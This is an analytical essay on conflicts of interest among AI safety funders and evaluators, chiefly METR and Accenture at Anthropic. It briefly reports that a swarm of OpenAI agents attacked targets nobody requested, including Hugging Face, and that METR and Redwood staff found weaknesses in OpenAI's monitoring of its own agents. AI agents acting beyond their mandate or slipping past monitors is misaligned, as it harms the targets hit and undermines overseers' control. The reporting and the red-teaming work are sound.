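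RAND had a more direct problem. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended to the Science Committee that advanced AI be licensed. In September 2023 he also became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose members of the company's board. RAND called him "financially disinterested", and trustees have no financial stake in the company. But a person who helps choose a company's directors has a duty to that company, which makes it awkward to also advise Congress on regulating it. Matheny left the trust that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

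One of his researchers, Jeff Alstott, had emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network in April 2023. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study the risks of advanced AI. RAND said that the proposal was unfinished and that the money had no bearing on its recommendations. Alstott was a well-known effective altruist and may well have written the same proposal without the grant, but the grant helped fund the institution whose reputation gave his opinion weight.

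### California's SB 1047

The argument about money became much more intense in 2024, when the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue if a model caused a catastrophe. One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit run by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy had given the nonprofit $5.2 million in late 2022.

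Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety and security tools. The version of the bill that passed would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. Critics said that Hendrycks was lobbying for a law that would bring customers to his own company, which was an ordinary conflict of interest.

In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he was divesting his stake and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. He was right that they also had a conflict of interest, and theirs was far larger. Divesting addressed the complaint that he stood to profit, but it couldn't address objections to his beliefs or his centre's donors.

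Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and warned of a "false sense of security". He didn't mention Hendrycks or effective altruism. He may have had reasons he didn't state, and the industry had lobbied hard, but the veto is poor evidence that he rejected the bill because of its ties to the movement.

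SB 1047 helps test whether the movement's donors were buying rules that suited their investments. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the company refused to support the bill until Wiener weakened it, partly by dropping a proposed state regulator. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, which had received $30 million from Open Philanthropy, opposed it. The Center for AI Safety therefore campaigned for a tougher law than either company wanted.

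Both sides have since put money into elections. Wiener ran for Congress, as did Alex Bores, a New York legislator who also championed AI safety. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that long posts on LessWrong urged readers to donate, and that many commenters said they were giving each man the $7,000 maximum. Bores raised $1.2 million on his first day, while new industry-funded political groups were expected to target both men. The candidates' donors were supporting a policy they believed in, which is normal politics, but their donations make it harder to present AI safety as a neutral technical field.

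### Critics with opposite complaints

David Sacks has called the network of funders and safety groups a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this theory, the movement funds research that frightens legislators into passing rules only the biggest companies can afford to follow. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley who has little else in common with Sacks, similarly warned in Politico in 2023 that licensing would entrench the leading companies.

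There is some evidence for this. Sam Altman asked Congress for licences, and Anthropic later backed a milder successor to SB 1047. But Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing in 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy argued that rules aimed only at the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups. SB 1047 applied only to such models, although start-ups that build on other companies' free models feared that those companies would stop releasing them.

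Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, worries less about start-ups than about who will be in charge. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) describes "overlapping institutions and fortunes" whose members agree only that the public shouldn't control the future. Palantir sells AI to the US military, so Sankar has his own interest in how the argument turns out.

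Some academic critics think the movement's money has narrowed people's idea of what AI safety is. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these support one another and have produced a community that combines moral convictions with claims to knowledge. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL bundle*, go further and trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies, including effective altruism, that they connect to eugenics. They think talk of "safety" helps AI companies avoid responsibility for the harm they already cause.

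Ahmed and colleagues' argument is easier to accept because it doesn't assume anyone has bad motives. If one donor pays for the courses, prizes and first jobs, people will tend to study the dangers that donor finds important. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the European civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch, shows that a group can share this worry and still take long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch objects to treating hypothetical superhuman AI as the only subject when existing models already need rules.

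Other critics think the movement is too gentle with AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Hendrycks (2026), who has also become a critic, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy machines. Both essays appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks's centre launched, so at least one of Open Philanthropy's past grantees is willing to publish attacks on the movement.

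An overseer can't satisfy all of these people. If it cut every tie to Anthropic, Williams would be pleased, but Gebru and Torres would still object to the overseer's ideas about the future, and Sacks would still object to the rules it recommended. If it spent more time on discrimination and privacy, as Raji might like, Sankar would probably see that as another attempt to restrict AI.

### From donors' shares to evaluators' verdicts

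Bak-Coleman (2026) makes the most careful version of the charge against evaluators in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, published conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies, including that they should be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman examined who funds and staffs the 12, and concluded that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that set up the evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators. He thinks that, with a few exceptions, these organisations belong to a network that grew on effective altruist money.

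Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. He and Tuna later moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit vehicle, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025).

Public filings don't confirm the $500 million figure. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, shows $5.86 billion in assets, including $2.41 billion in corporate stock and $2.34 billion in other investments, but the balance sheet doesn't list AI companies separately. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* puts total assets at $7.94 billion a year later, again without naming any holdings. The figure therefore rests on press reports, and a vehicle other than the foundation may hold the stake.

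If the figure is right, the stake is a small part of the couple's wealth. Coacci puts Moskovitz's fortune at $10 billion and the amount the couple have put in the foundation at another $10 billion, so the stake would be about 2.5% of the total. That doesn't fit the claim by METR's critics that its funders' wealth depends on Anthropic stock. But the share can grow quickly. If the stake rose tenfold and everything else stayed the same, it would be about a fifth of the total.

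The shares don't give Moskovitz control of Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. An outside investor can profit from Anthropic's success but has little say in what it does.

Grantees vary a lot in how much they depend on the funder. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's money, including grants of $55 million and $42 million. CSET says it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. That may be true, but its staff must know that losing this donor would probably force it to close. A group that gets 5% of its budget from Open Philanthropy has much less to fear from losing that support.

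The argument is weakest on staff moves between organizations, because it groups together very different cases. Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board while he worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, which gave him real power over the company until he left in 2024. Holden Karnofsky, the former Open Philanthropy leader married to Anthropic's president, has since joined the company (Fortune, 2025). By contrast, Bak-Coleman's main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a nonprofit that works on AI standards. Hedley used to work at OpenAI, CSET and Longview Philanthropy, another funder linked to the movement, but former employers can't dismiss him or cut his pay.

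A fair way to sort these links is by whether one person can pay, dismiss or overrule the other, or would gain from a particular verdict.

| Link | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET, Horizon and RAND | Possible influence, because the funder can stop paying |
| Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | Influence over Anthropic, until 2024 |
| Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic | A financial interest, but not control |
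| Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president | A financial interest, because couples usually share their wealth |
| Hedley's former jobs at OpenAI, CSET and Longview | Acquaintance |
| Forum accounts and conference talks | Acquaintance, and probably some shared beliefs |

Even the links in the top half of the table show only that someone could influence a verdict. Bak-Coleman doesn't identify an evaluation that a donor changed. He would say he doesn't need to, because he is asking whether the public can be expected to trust these evaluators. He imagines BP and Shell in place of the AI companies, with a charity called something like "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the inspectors.

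The comparison makes the arrangement look worse than it is. Moskovitz's fortune comes mostly from Facebook, and he says he invested in Anthropic to promote safety. A closer comparison would be a software billionaire who worries about climate change, owns some Shell shares and pays for inspections of oil companies. Most people would want to know about the shares, and many would want him to sell them, but they probably wouldn't see his inspectors as Shell's employees.

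A long list of personal ties can also make acquaintance look like coordination. In *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the conservative student paper the Stanford Review, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists coordinated a campaign to slow AI down. In July 2026, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Guidelight and another nonprofit, Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang ties Hedley to the movement through an old forum account, a 2016 conference talk and his job at Longview, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Wang dates Hedley's directorship at Longview to 2024, two years after FTX collapsed.

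Wang also notes that Anthropic is among the top sources of campaign money in 2025–26 for Obernolte and Ted Lieu, two congressmen who introduced AI bills that July. US law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so these totals count donations from employees and political committees. Both men had also asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, well before the donations. Wang's much better example is that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, which provides most of the money for a political committee called Jobs and Democracy. This funding is more direct evidence than anyone's forum account for the worry that an AI company is buying influence over its own regulation.

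### Would other money be better?

Defenders of the network say few others would pay for this work. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety by 2017, years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Both supporters and critics told Politico that its network had grown largely because Washington had so few staff who understood technology. The shortage of other funders is a good reason not to blame the grantees for taking the money, but it doesn't show that their work is unbiased, and it is a less convincing defense now that AI is a major political issue. The obvious alternatives also have problems, since companies would be paying for their own inspections and government money comes with political pressure.

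The small number of experts is a better defence against complaints about evaluators' old jobs than against complaints about their funding. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* explains that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which universities can't afford. Many researchers therefore feel they must work in industry to study the best models. If evaluators refused to hire anyone who had worked for an AI company, they would lose many of the people who know how these systems behave. But those people would be just as knowledgeable if someone else paid them, so the shortage doesn't explain why so many evaluators need the same donors.

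Moving shares into a charitable vehicle helps, but less than it seems to. Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would go back into philanthropy, so he shouldn't get any richer if the company does well. But the vehicle will have more to give away, so its staff and anyone who expects a grant from it will have a reason to hope that Anthropic's shares rise. Selling the shares and buying something unrelated to AI would solve this. The sale of FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic had a similar effect unintentionally. Fortune reports that the investment was sold for $884 million to repay the exchange's customers.

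Some individuals have kept their shares. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). In the LessWrong version, he says he'll try to stay financially comfortable with his Anthropic equity losing value, but admits "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". One reader asked why he was taking equity at all. The question is fair, although Carlsmith, as an employee, doesn't claim to be an independent check on the company.

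Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could make the problem much worse. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) predicts that the sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. The paper's tone is hostile, but the concern is reasonable. Some of Anthropic's staff are effective altruists, and they may give much of their new wealth to AI safety groups. Some of the evaluators' donors would then be people whose work the evaluators were checking. A rule against evaluators depending on Anthropic's money might not cover donations from its employees.

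The best reply to the charge is that grantees have opposed the companies, though some cases are better evidence than others. Encode supported Elon Musk's attempt in 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. That shows independence from OpenAI, but a donor with Anthropic shares might have welcomed it. SB 1047 is more convincing because the Center for AI Safety wanted a stronger bill than Anthropic did. Calls for slower AI development used to be good evidence too, since slower development would presumably cost Anthropic money. They became weaker evidence in September 2026, when Amodei started making the same call.

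## What happened when METR was proposed as a check on AI companies?

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development and promised to give outside evaluators such as METR "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but, as he put it, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

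An incident earlier that year had helped change his mind. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR had just investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, so it was an obvious name to mention, but it soon became a target of criticism.

### The campaign against effective altruism

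The Trump administration responded within three days. On Monday the president called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and by Tuesday the Defense Department, Emil Michael and David Sacks had all attacked effective altruism or groups linked to it. Their main argument, according to Scribner, was that the movement's view of AI safety would make America fall behind China. This is a serious objection to slowing down, because Chinese companies might not slow down too, but a much weaker one to outside evaluators, who can report that a model is dangerous without delaying anything themselves.

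By Thursday, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an administration that cast effective altruists as the enemy. The following week, a memo began to circulate inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, report in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He or she also named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who "built" the movement's network, and called their connections "the Anthropic knot".

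It's true that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, led Open Philanthropy, but Dario Amodei didn't found the movement and has repeatedly denied being a member. The memo also listed abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without directly connecting any of them to him. According to Curi and Caputo's sources, Trump's allies thought Dario Amodei was an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company was also critical of the movement, telling Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy".

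The administration didn't reject outside evaluation altogether. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House wanted the industry to police itself. One official told Curi that companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" if things were so dire. By mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

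Some White House officials objected to the existing evaluators, mainly for seeming too close to the top AI companies, and some AI executives agreed. The suggested replacements were not obviously better. Elon Musk thought American and Chinese companies could review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

### Did the attacks lead Anthropic to Accenture?

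On 18 September, six days after the essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would embed evaluators at Anthropic. The timing alone does not show that the attacks made Anthropic avoid METR and choose a firm that was unlikely to be called a cult.

No public evidence shows that the memo or the earlier attacks led to Anthropic's deal with Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the deal as a step towards the commitment in Amodei's essay. The memo started circulating the week after the announcement, so it can't have caused the deal. The earlier attacks came only three or four days before the announcement, which is very little time to arrange a partnership in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic also already had a multi-year commercial partnership with Accenture, announced the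 previous December (Anthropic, 2025). The attacks could still have affected when Anthropic made the announcement or how much it emphasized Accenture, but that is a guess.

Anthropic also kept working with METR. METR's staff had been working at the company since 12 August, a month before the essay, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). On 15 October, a month after the essay, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team had six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was therefore probably not trying to distance itself from METR's reputation.

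### Checking the ties

Critics alleged several ties between METR and the people it was supposed to check. Most are real, but some matter more than others.

The most striking tie is that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation on 9 September. METR didn't dispute this when Curi asked. A spokesperson replied that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended, which is consistent with METR and Redwood publishing their findings on 26 August. But that was only two weeks earlier, and board appointments usually take time to arrange, so it would help to know when OpenAI first approached him.

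There is no sign that the investigators went easy on OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three authors, discussed the findings in a podcast interview published under the quotation "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" (Patel 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*). Someone who thinks METR is alarmist may take that line as evidence of alarmism, but it is unlikely to have been published as a favour to OpenAI. The marriage is a bigger problem for METR's future work on OpenAI, because Christiano now has duties to the company's foundation, but it is almost no evidence about whether METR can judge Anthropic.

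Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left the company to work at METR, which ties METR to Anthropic. Anthropic can no longer promote or sack that person, so the main question is whether they kept any shares. Someone who hopes to be hired by the company has more reason to please it. METR disclosed such a case in November, when it said that a member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Declining the offer removes much of the worry about what the person wrote afterwards, but not about what they did while considering it.

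Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. In Kwak's account of cultural capture, social ties like these are one route to influence. They could affect even an evaluator who has never heard of effective altruism, because it is awkward to write a harsh report about people you see at lunch. Moving out of Constellation would be fairly easy, but it wouldn't help much now that six METR employees work in Anthropic's own offices. Embedding staff in a company creates such ties for any evaluator, including Accenture.

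METR also has ties to the movement's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, where Cotra ran the technical AI safety programme before she joined METR. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, shows that the evaluation team announced in September 2023 that it was leaving the center and took the name METR that December.

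Other charges are weaker. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR collaborates with RAND, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. The chief executive's views on immigration don't affect whether a model broke into a server. RAND's federal funding is also an odd objection, since the federal government was then attacking the movement METR supposedly belongs to.

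### "We don't take funding from frontier labs"

METR's main reply about money is that it doesn't accept funding from the leading AI companies. That is true of cash, but Gyges points out that METR accepts tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for when people use their models, and that these could be worth millions of dollars.

How much free tokens matter depends on how METR uses them. If it uses Anthropic's tokens to test Anthropic's models, the company is only providing the access that testing requires. But METR says it also uses companies' tokens for research and engineering, which makes them a subsidy, since it would otherwise have to buy them. The subsidy is probably not decisive, because METR could afford to buy a lot of tokens itself. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

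If that total includes the $10 million from the RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, the $10 million would be about a seventh of it. METR therefore depends less on one donor than CSET did, though its other donors may have similar interests. Gyges suspects that the money went to RAND on the understanding that it would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

Bass went much further, writing that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because its donors own Anthropic shares. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, and the phrase describes Accenture more accurately.

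### Independence, staff and authority

Gyges's essay is the most careful attack on the idea that METR could act as a check on Anthropic. It praises METR's professionalism and candour, and its three-part argument hardly depends on what anyone at METR believes about the far future.

Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they or their boss had lived with or dated people at the company they were reviewing. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic, and suggests that it pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. This is sensible because METR has disclosed "strong social ties" without saying what they are, so outsiders can't tell whether two people live together or only belong to the same running club.

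The second objection is that METR has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic has thousands. For the November assessment, discussed below, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about six months of work for one person. That was enough for some fifteen interviews, a review of internal data and a useful answer to one important question, but nowhere near enough to watch everything Anthropic does.

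Gyges's case is strongest on authority. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it wants, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. The comparison with banks therefore misleads readers who take it to mean that METR would have a supervisor's power. Amodei claimed only that banks offer a precedent for supervisors who work alongside employees, but he should have expected people to hear the broader claim.

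Events soon gave Gyges some support. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its own future access. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a bank couldn't have told its supervisor to skip part of an inspection.

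In November Amodei published a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. Only legislation would answer the objection about authority, because a company can always withdraw a voluntary concession, even one it made sincerely.

### The evaluator that Anthropic pays

Accenture doesn't have the ties to effective altruism that are a problem for METR. Faculty, its specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, testing their safeguards and assessing whether the models do what people want. Accenture also has far more staff than METR, so Gyges's complaint about staff numbers applies much less to it.

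However, Anthropic will directly fund Accenture's evaluation of its models. When it announced this, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and about 30,000 of its employees were to be trained on Claude under the companies' 2025 partnership. Part of Accenture's business is helping other companies use the models it will now evaluate.

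| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | Staff from Coefficient Giving, and $10 million from a RAND programme it funded | None reported |
| Payment from Anthropic | Free tokens but no cash | Paid directly |
| Other business with Anthropic | None reported | Largest Claude Code deployment, and a joint business group |
| What it risks by criticising Anthropic | Access | Fees, and possibly the partnership |

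Anthropic's money would be a small part of Accenture's revenue, which is tens of billions of dollars a year. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or well under 1%. Accenture's defenders can also point out that it has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients. But the people who write the evaluations may work in a unit that depends heavily on Anthropic, and they will know that colleagues elsewhere in the firm sell services built on Claude.

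Anthropic's rules, published four weeks after it chose Accenture, require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of Anthropic. Accenture as a whole may meet that requirement, but Faculty's evaluation team seems less likely to if Anthropic pays for the team's work.

Most people would find Accenture's conflict easier to understand than METR's, but it isn't necessarily more damaging. The two conflicts make different errors likely, so using both evaluators could help, as the earlier probability examples show. Suppose 20% of systems are unsafe. A sceptic thinks METR says "unsafe" regardless of the evidence half the time, that Accenture says "safe" regardless half the time, and that both otherwise judge independently with 90% accuracy. If both say "unsafe", the chance that the system is unsafe rises to 80%. If both say "safe", it falls below 2%. If METR says "unsafe" and Accenture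 says "safe", it stays at 20%.

A sceptic can learn a lot when two evaluators with opposite slants agree. If each says what the sceptic expected, the sceptic may learn nothing from their conclusions and would have to look at their evidence. At the time of the announcement, though, there were no standards for what embedded evaluators could see or how they should report it, so there was no guarantee that the two would examine the same things or publish enough for anyone to compare their evidence.

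Anthropic has also used SecureBio, a group that evaluates biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would be particularly useful here because an evaluator from outside the network could rerun them.

### Will employees talk to evaluators?

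An embedded evaluator also depends on employees being willing to talk to it. Suppose a company fired a safety researcher for giving an evaluator sensitive information, and the researcher replied that talking to the evaluator was part of the job. Both could be right, because the researcher could have shared something confidential while doing that job. The company might also be enforcing a genuine confidentiality rule more harshly because the researcher had annoyed it. Outsiders couldn't judge the dispute without knowing what the researcher had shared.

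Whoever was right, other employees might then hesitate to answer the evaluator's questions. That could make its findings less reliable without readers being able to tell. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by testing a company's systems itself, though it still needs the company to give it access. On 22 October METR released the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

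### What METR did with its access

Readers can partly check the predictions of METR's critics against its work. An evaluator protecting Anthropic would be expected to approve of what the company publishes, and an alarmist one to keep finding that the company's models are dangerous.

METR had criticised Anthropic well before the September dispute. In May METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's February risk report, which argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR said the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. It objected that a staff survey had too small a sample, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". But it agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since.

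On 1 September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 and disclosed that Anthropic had been able to review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. The arrangement announced in October was better. Under it, Anthropic can still require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

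On 5 November METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase, perhaps 80%.

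The other document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. In the public version of that report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

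The rounding matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" at twice the earlier rate. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at that rate, plausibly because of AI. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed this threshold when it wrote the August report. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close to the threshold the company thought it might be.

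An evaluator that existed to protect Anthropic would have had little reason to point this out, especially while the company was preparing to sell shares. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the models described in the August report posed a low risk of catastrophe, which an alarmist would have had little reason to do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff hadn't expected to find much acceleration, and people are usually more believable when they find something they weren't looking for.

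There are reasons not to make too much of this. In September, Amodei had already named faster AI progress as one of his main worries, so METR's headline finding supported his case for slowing down. It may even have appealed to investors, who tend to like a company that is improving its product twice as fast. Only the criticism of the August report clearly went against Anthropic's interests. In both the May and November reviews, METR faulted Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. That could be because the risk was low, or because METR was only willing to criticise its host up to a point.

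Cotra (2026), a METR staff member, was less restrained. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she wrote the next day that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. She stressed that the opinions were her own and that she hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. Anyone who suspects METR of alarmism will probably quote her post rather than the report. But her view on the threshold was close to Anthropic's own. She notes that the company had said in its share sale filing earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

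### The evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, since competitors would value details of how to improve models faster. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

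The remaining evidence is suggestive but not decisive. On an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4. A sceptical reader could conclude from these numbers that the acceleration was modest. METR is more confident, partly because it saw evidence it can't share.

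METR's ties matter more because Anthropic did not publish the data. If it had, a statistician who disliked effective altruism could have rerun the analysis, and nobody would need to consider METR's ties. METR admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and Anthropic had picked METR just after many people were told not to trust that judgment.

It also brings back the problem Amodei described in September. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. The November assessment probably narrowed that gap, but Anthropic still chose what the public could read. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could at least tell how much they were missing.

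Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as necessary for it to happen, though he would have preferred fewer. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then have the full report examined by people with no connection to METR, Anthropic or effective altruism.

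## Have attacks on effective altruism changed minds about AI oversight?

Anthropic kept working with METR after Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism in September 2026, but it already knew METR's work. Most voters and members of Congress didn't, so the attacks were more likely to influence them.

### How many people know the name?

The officials were attacking a movement that most Americans couldn't have described. The research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 people in April 2022, seven months before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and weighted the sample to match the US population (*How many people have heard of effective altruism?*). About 19% said they had heard of effective altruism, but far fewer passed checks of whether they really had. The group's later surveys found no surge in awareness after the collapse.

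| Survey | Said they had heard of effective altruism | Passed a lenient check | Passed a strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | 1% or less |

The decline in the table may not be real, because small shares are hard to compare. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, which reports the 2023 survey, calls its results roughly in line with those from 2022. It also disputes a YouGov poll of 1,000 people in which 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism. People often claim to know a term because they recognise the words in it. In the 2025 survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers made up.

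Rethink Priorities has its own ties to effective altruism and ran an earlier survey with the Centre for Effective Altruism. But it has little reason to invent the finding that hardly anyone can explain what effective altruism is.

FTX seems to have hurt the movement's reputation among the few people who knew it. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, people with a clear understanding of effective altruism gave it an average rating of 5.6 if they hadn't heard of FTX and 4.4 if they had. Those who had heard of FTX may have differed in other ways, such as following business news more closely, so the scandal may not explain the whole gap. The two groups were also tiny, together making up 1% of about 5,600 respondents, or about 56 people.

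Even so, most people who knew of the movement liked it. In 2025, 65% to 70% felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative. *Pulse 2024*, the previous survey in the series, found a closer split of 51% to 38% among those who passed the strict check, but there were too few people for the researchers to tell whether opinion had changed.

Rethink Priorities also gave everyone else a short description of the movement, which mentioned finding cost-effective charities and working on global poverty, factory farming and AI. In 2025, 57% of them liked the idea and 7% disliked it. More Democrats than Republicans liked it (67% against 50%). Approval had fallen slightly since 2024, with some of the largest drops among Republicans, who were already the least positive. The survey came well over a year before the Defense Department attacked the movement, so the partisan difference probably didn't start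 with that attack.

The description was friendly. People who first hear effective altruism described as putting "shrimp over families" will probably like it less, and many people must have been hearing of it for the first time in September 2026.

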